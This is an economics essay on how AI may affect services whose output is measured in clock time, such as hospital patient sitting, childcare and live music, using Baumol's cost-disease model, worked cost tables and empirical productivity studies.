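# Forecasting when AI will automate services bound to clock time

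## Services whose output is measured in time

A time-bound service is one whose output is a stretch of time spent with or for the customer, so a shorter session is a smaller or worse product. Examples include childcare, concerts, music lessons, therapy sessions and night nursing. Economists have long held that such work resists productivity growth, because an hour of attention seems to need an hour of somebody's labour. That makes it hard to forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect these jobs. Faster work benefits a client who wants a translation, but not a parent who needs childcare until six o'clock.

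Hospital sitting is about as pure an example of a service measured in time as any job. A confused patient may climb out of bed and fall, or pull out a drip, so the hospital puts somebody in the room. Swiss hospitals call this person a *Sitzwache*, or "sitting guard". *The use of patient sitters at a Swiss hospital* (Kramer, Schubert and Çekmen, 2023) reports that 631 of 27,855 inpatients at a 500-bed hospital in 2018, or 2.3%, had a sitter for at least four hours. Their median age was 78 and their median sitting time was 18 hours, though one patient had almost 670 hours, equivalent to four weeks without a break. Some sitters were paid nursing students or assistants, and others were volunteers under the hospital chaplaincy. Outside the palliative unit, the volunteers worked only nights.

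A patient sitter's job is mostly to keep the patient from falling or pulling out tubes. Nobody can finish that job early, and a sitter with twice the skill still has to stay for the whole shift.

In English hospitals, a member of staff may watch either a single patient ("specialling") or a small group ("cohorting"). *A mixed-methods multi-site case study of a person-centred intervention* (Handley, Theodosopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes both practices for patients with dementia. In the hospitals that *Implementing recommended falls prevention practices for older patients in hospitals in England* covers, the group is usually a bay of four beds. Watching four patients together takes a quarter of the staff time per patient that specialling does, and each patient still has someone watching all night.

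### Labour as instrument and labour as product

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) gives the classic account of why such work differs from manufacturing. In manufacturing, labour is a means of making the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours went into it, so the maker can keep cutting those hours without the buyer losing anything. In other work, labour is for practical purposes the end product, and buyers judge quality by the amount of it. In teaching, for example, people often treat class size as a critical index of quality. Baumol thought that elementary classes of 50 would cause deep concern, and that even the idea of a college lecture for 2,000 was disquieting. His extreme case was live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes its five players a total of 2.5 hours of labour, and he thought critics and audiences would worry about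 any attempt to reduce that.

From this, Baumol argued that services in which labour is the product must grow steadily more expensive relative to goods, an effect economists now call cost disease. But the slow-growing sector in his argument is broader than time-bound services. It also includes retailing, fine pottery and made-to-measure clothes, whose customers are not paying for time. A customer still gets a whole pot if a machine makes it faster, but a patient who is watched for only half the night is alone for the other half.

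Baumol also cautioned that the difference was a matter of degree. He noted that the jet aeroplane had raised the productivity of a New York professor who flew to California to lecture, and that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity.

### The customer's hour and the worker's hour

The 2.5 man-hours include only the players' time. If ten people listen in a drawing room, they receive five customer-hours of music in total, where a customer-hour is one hour of service received by one customer. Each customer-hour takes half a worker-hour, where a worker-hour is one paid hour of a worker's time. In a hall with 500 listeners, the same performance provides 250 customer-hours, each taking a hundredth of a worker-hour, and every listener still sits through the whole piece. So the time each customer spends may be fixed even when the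 worker time needed per customer is not, and describing labour as "the product" makes it easy to confuse the two.

Two numbers connect customer-hours to worker-hours. Customers per worker, *n*, is how many customers one worker serves at once. Contact share, *u*, is the share of a worker's paid time spent serving customers rather than on records, travel or waiting. One customer-hour takes 1/(*n* × *u*) worker-hours. For a one-to-one sitter who never leaves the room, both numbers are 1. In the four-bed bay, *n* is 4. *Implementation of a Continuous Video Monitoring Program to Decrease Inpatient Falls* evaluates a Connecticut hospital's programme that raised *n* further by having one technician per shift watch several high-risk patients on video.

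The number of clients per worker, *n*, can also fall below 1. Some people need two carers at once, which makes *n* a half. Bradford Council, an English local authority, charges £26.12 for home support with one carer and £52.24 with two, according to its *Care Rates for 2026/2027*. Day care on the same price list costs about £10.81 an hour, whether the client comes for three hours or eight. The most likely reason for the lower price is that a day centre worker looks after several people at once.

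Hospitals already publish something close to the ratio of worker-hours to customer-hours. NHS England's *Care hours per patient day (CHPPD) data* divide the hours that nurses, midwives and healthcare assistants work on a ward by the number of patients. In its example, 2,700 staff hours and 300 patients give 9.0. NHS England describes the 300 as a daily average, but the result is in hours per patient per day only if the 300 counts patient-days over the whole month, such as ten patients on each of thirty nights. Nine hours in twenty-four is 0.375 worker-hours per hour of a patient's stay. Having a worker sit with one patient around the clock takes 24 hours per patient day. The measure includes time spent preparing medicines and updating records, so it doesn't separate *n* from *u*. A ratio of 0.375 could mean four patients per worker with two thirds of the shift in contact, or eight patients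 with one third. NHS England notes that the measure also doesn't show whether the care was good.

Travel separates the customer's time from the worker's most completely. A passenger must sit through the ride, but a trip in a driverless taxi takes about as long as one with a human driver and requires no worker-hours at the wheel.

Payment by the hour is a poor guide to whether a service's output is measured in time. Lawyers have long billed by the hour, but a client who orders a contract wants the document. Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which the Supreme Court of Virginia approved that November, allows hourly bills to cover only the hours a lawyer actually spent. Lawyers who charge another kind of fee need not reduce it solely because generative AI lets them draft much faster, if clients still get value from the output. This reasoning does not extend to a hospital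 sitter, who provides less of the service by leaving early.

Eurostat-OECD (2014), a guide for statisticians who track service prices, treats duration as part of the product mainly where clients take a direct part in creating the service, which happens more in consumer services than in business ones. For most business services, how long a job takes reflects productivity, not quality. Where the only recorded price is an hourly charge, the guide calls for a productivity adjustment, since an accountant who finishes sooner at the same hourly rate has in effect cut the price of the accounts.

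In the care that English councils buy, by contrast, the time billed is, for the most part, also what the client needs. Councils paid outside providers of supported living, which helps people who need care to live in their own homes, an average of £22.95 per contact hour in 2025 to 2026, according to the government's *Market Sustainability and Improvement Fund (MSIF)* figures.

### What sets the length

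Time-bound services differ in what fixes their duration, and therefore in what a machine would have to do to supply them.

The work being performed sets the length of a performance, and rushing a quintet to finish in twenty minutes does not improve it. The audience can be any size, and the music can be played live or from a recording.

Watching lasts as long as the danger does or, with small children, as long as the parents are away. Police patrols are another example; Baumol wrote that nothing could substitute for one in a crime-ridden neighbourhood. Watching and being ready to respond are different services, and buyers pay for them differently. Bradford Council lists a "waking night" at £23.20, the same as its ordinary hourly rate for supported living, and a "sleeping night" at £100.73. If the waking rate is hourly, as it appears to be, nine hours with a worker who stays awake cost about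 £209, about twice the price of a worker who sleeps on the premises and gets up if something happens.

The pace of washing, dressing and feeding depends on the body of the person receiving care. A carer can hurry a frail person through breakfast, but this does the person some harm. The work requires physical help as well as presence, and it sometimes takes two carers.

Lessons and therapy go at the pace of the learner or patient, who needs time to follow, practise, object and change their mind. The worker mostly talks and listens, which can be done remotely. This is one reason to expect AI to automate this work sooner than physical services such as making breakfast.

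Travel fits the definition worst. Eurostat-OECD note that buyers prefer faster transport, so a quicker trip over the same route is a better product. Taxi rides still belong with the rest because something has to drive the car for the whole trip, however fast traffic moves.

A single job often combines several kinds of service. A sitter watches a patient, may help them to the toilet, and may talk with them if they are frightened at night, so the amount of care in an eight-hour shift can vary widely. Handley and colleagues write that constant observation could in theory let staff get to know a patient, but that this rarely happens because the people assigned may have little training in dementia care and the hospital focuses on risk.

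### Tasks, exposure and AI in late 2026

Economists who study technology and work usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, where a task is one activity within a job, such as writing up notes. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) defines automation as technology that lets capital replace labour in tasks that labour used to do. An occupation is displaced when automation removes most of its jobs, which takes much more than the loss of a few tasks.

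Exposure, which is weaker than either, is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. The models judged whether a current AI system could at least halve the time each task takes at equal quality. A plain yes scored 1, a yes that depended on further software or on image understanding scored ½, and a no scored 0. An occupation's index is the average of these scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. Mouchel and colleagues stress that the index is not the share of the occupation that will be automated.

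An hour of watching fails this test almost by definition, because watching for half as long is worse watching. The raters also had to score tasks dominated by physical or in-person demands as unexposed, and to assume a system with no physical sensors or moving parts. A low score for sitters or childminders therefore means that an office chatbot would not speed them up. It does not show whether a camera could let one person watch eight rooms, or whether a machine could do all the watching.

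Averaging also treats an occupation's tasks as if they added up, when one task may be a bottleneck for the rest, as *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) explains. If a hospital sitter spends a tenth of the night on notes that AI could write, the job's exposure is 0.1, but the hospital saves no worker-hours because someone must still stay with the patient.

In late 2026, AI is far more capable at desk work than at physical work. Mouchel and colleagues assume a system that can reason, plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software through a worker's own accounts. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that virtually all visible progress has been in work that can be done inside a computer, while robots are still mostly in test sites and demonstration videos. The robot maker Figure reported in September that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of chores such as bed-making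 and towel-folding in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A model without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%, but even 56% is far below what a frail client would need. Driving is the main exception. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with Waymo's driverless taxis, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 1,528,823 driverless rides in California for September.

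### Two hypotheses

Demand for time might slow the adoption of AI. If customers still want a full hour, software can't speed up the service, and people would keep doing the work long after offices have automated much of theirs. Some of this work is also relational, meaning that its value to the buyer depends partly on a human doing it. Alternatively, demand for time might fix only how much time the customer receives. Providers would then supply the same hours with fewer workers, or with workers who do different things during them.

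A ward where eight patients each need watching through a ten-hour night provides 80 customer-hours of service. With one sitter per patient, this takes 80 worker-hours. If timed demand slows adoption, it will still take about 80 some years from now, however good the software gets. If timed demand only reorganises the work, the 80 customer-hours will remain but the worker-hours will fall, to 20 with four patients per sitter and to 10 if one person can watch all eight on a screen.

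Customer-hours hold steady under both hypotheses, so long sessions and full concert halls are not evidence for either. Headcounts can also mislead, because an ageing population may need more watching, and hospitals could then employ more sitters even while the labour needed for each hour a patient is watched halved. The measure to track is worker-hours per customer-hour, though a fall in it is not necessarily due to AI, since one sitter can watch a four-bed bay without any software.

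Changes in the content of the work are harder to measure. Handley and colleagues gave staff on wards in three English hospitals simple paper tools for learning about the patients they were watching. Over twelve weeks, some staff began starting conversations unrelated to any task, though the priority given to avoiding risk did not change. The work had changed a little, with no change in *n*. AI that took over the notes could have a similar effect, which only evidence on how workers spend their minutes would reveal. But if every small change in what a sitter does counted in favour of the reorganisation hypothesis, the hypothesis would be impossible to refute, so a fall in worker-hours per customer-hour is a better test.

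Customer-hours may also change, in which case neither hypothesis describes what happens. When listeners replace concerts with recordings, customer-hours at concerts fall. A half-hour quintet still takes five musicians half an hour, so the worker-hours per remaining customer-hour rise.

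## Why an hour of service grows dearer

A hospital has to pay its sitters today's wages even if they work exactly as sitters did fifty years ago. If it paid less, they would leave for shops, factories and offices, where workers produce more in an hour than they used to and earn more for it. So an hour of sitting costs more even though the work hasn't changed. Baumol set out this reasoning in a two-sector model in 1967.

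### The two-sector model

Innovation, investment and larger scale keep raising output per worker-hour in the progressive sector, while in the stagnant sector it rises only occasionally. Baumol held that an activity's sector depends mainly on its technology and little on historical accident. He also assumed, mostly to simplify the algebra, that labour is the only cost and that both sectors pay the same hourly wage, which rises as fast as productivity in the progressive sector.

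If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the amounts of labour in the stagnant and progressive sectors, their outputs after *t* years are:

*Y*₁ = *aL*₁

*Y*₂ = *bL*₂eʳᵗ

Here *a* and *b* are constants, *r* is the yearly rate of productivity growth, and eʳᵗ is the factor by which anything growing steadily at that rate has multiplied after *t* years. At 2% for 50 years it is 2.72. A wage that starts at *W* has reached *W*eʳᵗ by then. Dividing each sector's wage bill by its output gives the cost of one unit:

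*C*₁ = *W*eʳᵗ*L*₁ / *aL*₁ = *W*eʳᵗ/*a*

*C*₂ = *W*eʳᵗ*L*₂ / *bL*₂eʳᵗ = *W*/*b*

In the progressive sector, higher productivity exactly offsets higher wages, so the unit cost stays constant. In the stagnant sector nothing offsets them, so the unit cost rises at the rate *r*. The ratio of the stagnant sector's unit cost to the progressive sector's is *b*eʳᵗ/*a*, which does not depend on the wage. As long as both sectors pay the same wage, stagnant services therefore become more expensive relative to goods, whatever happens to the general wage level.

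For a time-bound service, *a* is the number of customer-hours that one worker-hour provides, which is *n* × *u*. Holding *a* constant means workers never serve more customers at once and never spend more of their paid time with them. Suppose a hospital replaces one-to-one sitting with one sitter for a four-bed bay. The cost of watching one patient for an hour drops by three quarters, but if wages grow 2% a year, it returns to its old level after 69 years. To keep the cost down permanently, the hospital would have to raise *n* or *u* by 2% every year.

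Baumol derived four propositions:

1. The cost of a unit of stagnant output rises without limit, while the cost of a unit of progressive output stays the same.
2. Unless demand for it is highly inelastic, stagnant output tends to shrink relative to progressive output, and it may eventually vanish.
3. If the two outputs stay in a constant ratio, the stagnant sector absorbs more and more of the labour force, and the progressive sector's share of workers approaches zero.
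4. If the two outputs stay in a constant ratio and the labour force does not grow, the growth rate of the whole economy approaches zero.

If the ratio of the two outputs stays constant, *L*₁/(*L*₂eʳᵗ) equals a constant *K*, the ratio of stagnant to progressive labour at the start. Since the two kinds of labour add up to the whole labour force, the stagnant sector's share of it is *K*eʳᵗ/(1 + *K*eʳᵗ). Total output, measured as a weighted sum of the two outputs, is then proportional to eʳᵗ/(1 + *K*eʳᵗ) and grows at the rate *r*/(1 + *K*eʳᵗ).

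### Fifty years at 2% and at 10%

Suppose half of all workers start in each sector, so that *K* is 1. The table shows the economy over 50 years in two cases, with productivity in the progressive sector growing at 2% a year in the first and 10% in the second, as it might if AI made very fast progress in work that is not bound to clock time.

| Productivity growth | Year | Relative cost of stagnant output | Stagnant sector's share of labour | Growth of total output | Total output |
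|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 25 | 1.6 | 62% | 0.76% | 1.24 |
| 2% | 50 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.54% | 1.46 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 50% | 5.00% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.69% | 1.46 |
| 10% | 25 | 12 | 92% | 0.76% | 1.85 |
| 10% | 50 | 148 | 99% | 0.07% | 1.99 |

At 2% a year, the cost of the service relative to goods rises 2.7-fold over 50 years. If wages were the only cost and goods prices stayed the same, the £22.95 that English councils pay for a contact hour of supported living would rise to about £62 by the mid-2070s.

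At 10%, the economy reaches the same costs and job shares in ten years. After 50 years, the service costs 148 times as much relative to goods, and more than 99% of workers are in the stagnant sector. Growth also slows sooner. After about 25 years, the economy with fast progress is growing more slowly than the other, although it is richer at every date. Neither economy can more than double its total output, because the outputs of the two sectors must grow together and the stagnant sector can at most double its output, by taking in the other half of the workforce.

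Modest differences in productivity growth have large effects if they last. Baumol compares watchmaking with live violin playing in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*. Over three hundred years, the number of watches one person could make in a year rose more than a hundredfold, while productivity in violin playing probably did not double. A hundredfold rise over three centuries is only about 1.5% a year.

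Someone whose pay keeps up with these rising costs can still afford the service. In the model, an hour of sitting always costs 1/*a* hours of an ordinary worker's pay, while the same worker can buy far more goods over time. Baumol (2006) argues more generally in *The Arts in the “New Economy”* that if productivity is rising in most activities, even slowly in some, society can afford more of everything, and the belief that it must cut back on the arts or health care is a kind of "money illusion".

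Rising service prices are a problem for buyers whose income does not rise with wages, such as a pensioner with a price-linked pension or a council that can't easily raise taxes. Baumol's 1967 paper was about American cities, which spent most of their money on schools, police, hospitals and similar services. He concluded that their budgets would keep growing even with honest and competent management. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) reaches a related result in a model where machines do some of the work. In the model, the private sector starts out more automated than public services, so the unit cost of public services rises whenever labour becomes more expensive relative to having machines do a task.

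### Whether customers keep paying

The table assumes that customers keep buying the service in a fixed ratio to goods, however expensive it becomes. Baumol said this could happen if governments subsidised the service, if buyers hardly responded to its price, or if they wanted much more of it as they got richer.

In the opposite case, buyers always divide their spending between the two sectors in the same proportions. With labour as the only cost, each sector's share of spending is also its share of workers, so the workforce stays evenly split. After 50 years of 2% annual productivity growth in the other sector, the stagnant sector provides as many hours as it did at the start, while the other sector produces 2.7 times as much. Stagnant output relative to goods has therefore fallen to 37% of its former level. The stagnant sector would lose workers only if buyers responded more strongly to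 price than this.

Baumol thought that college teaching was close to the fixed-ratio case. Many attractive jobs seemed to require a degree, so families kept paying higher fees. Other services were easier to give up. He wrote that large country houses had virtually disappeared because running them allowed little gain in productivity and the cost put off even wealthy people. Fine restaurants might shrink to a luxury trade, theatres might come to depend on donations, and amateurs might take over more of the acting, music-making and cooking. He worried that quality would suffer, since an amateur is often a poor substitute for a professional.

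Concerts are easier to do without than someone to watch a confused patient. Childcare is somewhere in between, because a parent with a job needs it but a grandparent may provide it instead of a nursery. When unpaid people take over, paid worker-hours per customer-hour fall, even though no machine is involved and the child still has an adult's attention all day. The volunteers who sat with patients at night in the Swiss hospital lower the ratio in the same way.

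### Services with a fast part and a slow part

Few services are purely stagnant. *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, 1985) extended the model to activities that use a progressive input and a stagnant one in fixed proportions. Its example was television, where an hour of new programming needs an hour of performance in front of cameras, which takes as much labour as a play in a theatre, and an hour of transmission, which electronics keep making cheaper.

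Suppose that performance starts as 20% of the cost of a broadcast hour, that its cost rises by 2% a year, and that the cost of transmission falls by 5% a year. The total falls for 33 years, to 54% of its starting level, then starts to rise because there is little transmission cost left to save. An observer who saw only the first three decades would think that television had escaped the cost disease. Performance makes up about half of the total after 20 years and 89% after 50, and the rate at which the total rises approaches that of a theatre performance. The three economists called such activities "asymptotically stagnant".

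Computing in the 1970s looked like another case. Baumol cites estimates that software and other "handicraft" work rose from perhaps 20% of computing budgets to some 80% in ten years, as hardware became cheaper. If computing had used hardware and labor in fixed proportions, hardware would have had to become sixteen times cheaper relative to programmers' time to produce that shift.

The same pattern could appear in a hospital that monitors patients by camera. If software made the cameras and storage nearly free, but the hospital still needed one technician for every eight patients, the cost of monitoring one patient for an hour would approach an eighth of the technician's hourly pay, and would then rise with that pay.

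Television needs an hour of performance for each hour broadcast, however many people watch, so doubling a programme's audience halves its cost per viewer-hour. Baumol credited the mass media with gains in 1967, but in 2006 he still maintained that they were not generally immune to rising costs, because performers' costs come to dominate their budgets. That is true of the cost of making an hour of television, but whether the cost of watching one also rises depends on how fast audiences grow. In the ward, the cost of monitoring each patient similarly depends on whether one technician can watch eighty patients instead of eight.

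### Rising incomes

In Baumol's model, jobs move into services because services become more expensive and people keep buying them. Jobs may also move into services because people want to spend a larger share of their money on them as they get richer, even if prices don't change. Economists call the first mechanism a price effect and the second an income effect.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, which *Econometrica* published the following January, estimated the size of each. Their equation for jobs in services relative to manufacturing is:

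log(*L*ₛ/*L*ₘ) = (1 − σ) log(*p*ₛ/*p*ₘ) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1) log *C* + a constant for each country

The first term is the price effect, where *p*ₛ/*p*ₘ is the price of services relative to manufactured goods. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much buyers switch away from whatever becomes more expensive. If σ is 0, they buy the two in fixed proportions, and if σ is 1, they spend a fixed share on each. The second term is the income effect, where *C* is real consumption and ε is above 1 if demand for services grows faster with income than demand for manufactured goods. The three economists fitted this equation and a similar one for agriculture to postwar data on 39 countries, from Ghana to the United States, averaging 42 years per country.

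They estimated σ at 0.57, so buyers do switch away from services as the price rises, but not enough to keep services' share of spending from rising too. If the 50-year example uses this estimate instead of fixed proportions, and leaves out income effects, the stagnant sector's share of jobs rises from 50% to 61% at 2% growth, rather than to 73%. At 10% growth, it rises to 90%.

Comin and colleagues then estimated how much of the movement in each country's job shares came from prices and how much from incomes. Between manufacturing and services, price effects alone accounted for 27% of the variation that the model predicted within countries, and income effects alone for 84%. The two add up to more than 100% because they are not independent. If prices are credited with the full 27%, incomes account for the remaining 73%. Between agriculture and manufacturing, income effects accounted for 98%.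 *What will be scarce?*, an essay by Imas that applies the result to AI, gives the overall share for income effects as more than 75%, slightly above the "over 73%" in the 2020 text.

The finding is less secure for rich countries. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, price effects alone accounted for 36% of the movement between manufacturing and services. Boppart's earlier study of the United States had found that prices and incomes mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues put part of the difference down to Boppart's demand equation, in which buyers respond less and less to price as the economy grows. When they fitted both kinds of equation to the same artificial data, Boppart's kind attributed four times as much of the movement to prices.

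"Services" is also a broad category. In the study's analysis of American household budgets, it includes housing, utilities and television subscriptions, so a high income elasticity for services as a whole does not show that richer families buy more hours of anyone's time. Imas reports that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the gap was larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Those categories are closer to time-bound services, though they still include much besides time, such as food and buildings.

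Income effects make customers more likely to keep buying hours of service as they get more expensive, so the fixed-ratio case is less artificial than it looks. They also mean that employment in timed services could grow even if productivity in those services kept pace with the rest of the economy. Imas therefore treats cost disease as an amplifier. As AI makes many goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and spend more on services where a human matters to them, and cost disease adds to that spending if those services are also hard to automate. This requires the gains from AI to reach people who would spend them on such services, and Imas allows that labour's share of total income may fall.

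### What the model takes as given

Stagnation is a premise of the model. Baumol acknowledged in 2006 that once the productivity of an activity falls behind, it is "mere tautology" that its relative cost in labour and other inputs must rise. The model can therefore forecast the price of childcare and the number of people who work in it if childcare stays stagnant, but not whether a new technology will reach childcare. Using the model to argue that AI won't reach childcare assumes the conclusion.

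Baumol's classification shows the risk of assuming that an activity will stay labour-intensive. He counted software production among the handicraft activities whose labour was very nearly irreducible, or at least resisted large reductions. Coey (2025), an essay on what cost disease implies for AI, uses code as its example of a product with exploding productivity and houses as its example of a stagnant one.

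Coey's main argument is that slow growth in the whole economy is compatible with radical change in many sectors. In the simplest version, people want houses and code in equal amounts, and half the workforce makes each. As coding becomes more productive, workers move into building until nearly everyone is a builder, and growth falls to zero. But growth statistics weight each sector by its share of spending, and code becomes so cheap that its share goes to zero, so even an enormous rise in its output adds almost nothing to measured growth. If statisticians valued output at fixed prices, growth need not fall to zero.

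In Coey's example, how much richer people become depends on σ. If they insist on equal amounts of houses and code, their welfare can at most double, however cheap code gets. If σ is 0.57, the ceiling is about five times the starting level, and at 0.9 it is about a thousand times. Coey's claim that society could be "massively richer" with zero growth is right only if abundant products are fairly good substitutes for scarce ones. Coey adds that people try to create better substitutes, because the more expensive the stagnant product becomes, the more money there is in inventing an alternative, as recorded music was to live performance.

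Growth might not fall to zero. Oulton's *Must the growth rate decline?*, a paper from the Bank of England's research programme on services, points out that Baumol's conclusion about growth holds only if every industry sells to final customers. The result is quite different if some industries sell to other firms. Most childcare and nursing goes to final customers, so this objection matters more for the growth rate than for the cost of an hour of care.

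Another premise is that the boundary between the sectors stays fixed. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines can take over new tasks. If automation stopped at some fixed set of tasks, the usual Baumol logic would apply, and the automated tasks would become so cheap that capital's share of the economy fell to zero. In the model, however, automation keeps spreading, and this outweighs the Baumol effect even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The result depends on machines improving at newly automated tasks about as quickly as at those automated earlier. That may be realistic for office work, where one AI system can learn many related tasks, but washing a frail person has little in common with the tasks that machines already do well.

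The link between sitters' pay and productivity elsewhere may also fail. In Baumol's model, sitters' pay rises because the progressive sector still needs workers and pays them more as they produce more. If AI systems did that sector's work with hardly any people, the hospital would no longer have to raise sitters' pay as the sector grew, and an hour of sitting might not become more expensive. The 148-fold rise in the table assumes that AI makes workers elsewhere much more productive without replacing them. Where wages rise, the hospital also has more reason to buy a machine, an option the model leaves out because labour is its only cost.

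## Productivity in slow-growing services since 1948

Baumol's model predicts that an industry whose productivity growth lags by one percentage point a year will see its relative price rise by about one percent a year. Nordhaus tested this and the model's other predictions on US industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2006). The relative prices of stagnant industries, those with slow productivity growth, clearly rose. Outside manufacturing, industries with faster productivity growth tended to add hours and jobs more slowly. Overall productivity growth tended to fall as stagnant industries took a larger share of the economy.

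Output in stagnant industries also fell relative to output in other industries, so American buyers did not buy services and goods in the fixed ratio that produces Baumol's most extreme results.

### The cost to growth

The movement of workers into slow-growing industries has modestly reduced US productivity growth. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) compares actual growth from 1949 to 2019 with an estimate of what it would have been if each of 63 industries had kept its share of the economy from around 1950. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital together, grew by 0.57% a year, against 0.81% with the old mix of industries. After seventy years, it was 1.49 times its starting level instead of 1.76 times.

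Baumol's limiting case, in which growth approaches zero, has not occurred. The drag on productivity growth from workers moving out of fast-growing industries rose from 0.09 percentage points a year in the 1950s to 0.48 in the 1980s, then fell to 0.13 in the 2010s. But output per unit of labour grew by only 0.45% a year from 2009 to 2019, the slowest rate of the seven decades, and such moves reduce overall growth by less when the fast-growing industries slow down.

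Nordhaus estimated a larger drag, between 0.27 and 0.89 percentage points depending on the method. Duernecker and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the period, since Nordhaus's data stop before two decades when the drag was fairly mild, and partly to method. Nordhaus compared the industry mix at the start with the mix at the end, whereas they compared the starting mix with the actual mix in each year.

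### Why the drag may shrink

Duernecker and colleagues expect cost disease to be milder in the future than in the past. One reason is that goods production is now only about a fifth of the American economy, so few workers are left to move out of it. The other is what happens within services.

They divided 37 service industries into 20 progressive ones, whose productivity grew faster than the service-sector average, and 17 stagnant ones. In their model, the ratio of spending on stagnant services to spending on progressive services grows each year by approximately

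(1 − σ)(*g*ₚ − *g*ᵤ) + (εᵤ − εₚ)*g*꜀

Here *g*ₚ and *g*ᵤ are productivity growth in progressive and stagnant services, so stagnant services become relatively more expensive at the rate *g*ₚ − *g*ᵤ. Real consumption grows at *g*꜀, and εᵤ − εₚ is positive if people favour stagnant services more as they get richer. σ measures substitution between these two kinds of service, whereas Comin and colleagues' estimate of 0.57 was for substitution among agriculture, manufacturing and services as a whole.

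Duernecker and colleagues infer that this σ is above 1 from a change around 1970. Until then, the relative price of stagnant services and their share of service spending both rose. Afterwards the relative price rose faster, but the share levelled off. If buyers had been unwilling to switch, the faster price rise should have pushed the share up faster. The pattern makes sense if richer households want more stagnant services but switch away from them as prices rise, with the two effects cancelling out after 1970. Household spending surveys from 1999 to 2015 support the income effect. In one set of estimates, a household with 10% more income spent about 11.2% more on stagnant services, 10.7% more on progressive ones and 7.7% more on goods.

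When σ is above 1 and *g*ᵤ is below some threshold, the stagnant share of spending shrinks towards zero, however strongly richer people favour stagnant services. A lower *g*ᵤ makes the prices of these services rise faster, which drives buyers away. It also slows consumption growth, which weakens the effect of rising incomes on demand.

When buyers switch away from an expensive time-bound service, they receive fewer customer-hours of it, so the switch is better for economic growth than for people who need the service. The categories are also very broad. The stagnant group includes hospitals, restaurants and law firms, and the progressive group includes airlines, shops and telephone companies. A household can eat out less and spend more on streaming, but averages across all services cannot show whether it would give up a night nurse for anything in the progressive group. The stagnant industries'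 share of service employment kept rising even though spending levelled off.

### Nine industries

Growth rates also differ widely between the industries within these averages. The table gives Duernecker and colleagues' growth rates for nine of them and the level that each rate implies after 72 years. Output is value added (an industry's sales minus the cost of the inputs it buys) adjusted for prices, and labour is adjusted for skill.

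| Service industry | Growth in output per unit of labour, per year | Level in 2019 (1947 = 1) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting and telecommunications | 4.74% | 30 | Progressive |
| Social assistance, including child day care | 2.32% | 5.3 | Progressive |
| Retail trade | 2.12% | 4.6 | Progressive |
| Performing arts, spectator sports and museums | 1.46% | 2.9 | Progressive |
| Outpatient health care | 0.69% | 1.6 | Stagnant |
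| Education | 0.65% | 1.6 | Stagnant |
| Legal services | 0.37% | 1.3 | Stagnant |
| Hospitals, nursing homes and residential care | 0.11% | 1.1 | Stagnant |
| Transit and ground passenger transport, including taxis | −0.74% | 0.6 | Stagnant |

As Baumol would have expected, output per unit of labour in hospitals and nursing homes rose by only about 8% in 72 years, while in goods industries it more than quadrupled. Live performance, Baumol's own example, is in the progressive group, perhaps because television has enlarged its audience. Child day care belongs to an industry whose measured productivity grew fivefold. Nursery workers are unlikely to mind five times as many children each as they once did, so this figure probably owes more to how statisticians measure the industry's output than to changes in nurseries.

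### When hours worked count as output

Many care services have no market price, or only one that a government sets, so statisticians often value their output by what goes into it. Gu and Li (2015) note in *Productivity in Residential Care Facilities in Canada, 1984-2009* that Canada's national accounts measured residential care this way. If output is measured as the number of hours staff work, output per hour is always 1, so measured productivity growth is zero.

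Suppose the ward with eight patients to watch for ten hours goes from one sitter per patient to one for every four, and an hour of shared watching is worth only 90% as much as one-to-one watching because the sitter sometimes reaches a falling patient too late.

| Measure of output | Output before | Output after | Worker-hours before | Worker-hours after | Productivity after (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
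| Worker-hours | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Customer-hours | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Customer-hours adjusted for quality | 80 | 72 | 80 | 20 | 3.6 |

A statistician who measures output in worker-hours would record a 75% fall in output and no change in productivity. If sitters' pay also rose from £10 to £15 an hour over the same period, a price index based on wages would rise by half, even though the cost of watching one patient for an hour had fallen from £10 to £3.75. The service would wrongly appear to be a clear case of cost disease.

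Gu and Li built a direct measure of output for Canadian care homes to compare with inputs. Direct counts of residents or customer-hours, however, don't reflect what happens during that time. Yang, Forder and Nizalova (2016), in *Measuring the productivity of residential long-term care in England*, point out that the usual comparison of total output with total inputs ignores changes in quality and in how much help people need. If homes admit frailer residents and hire more staff to look after them, productivity appears to fall even though nobody is working less effectively.

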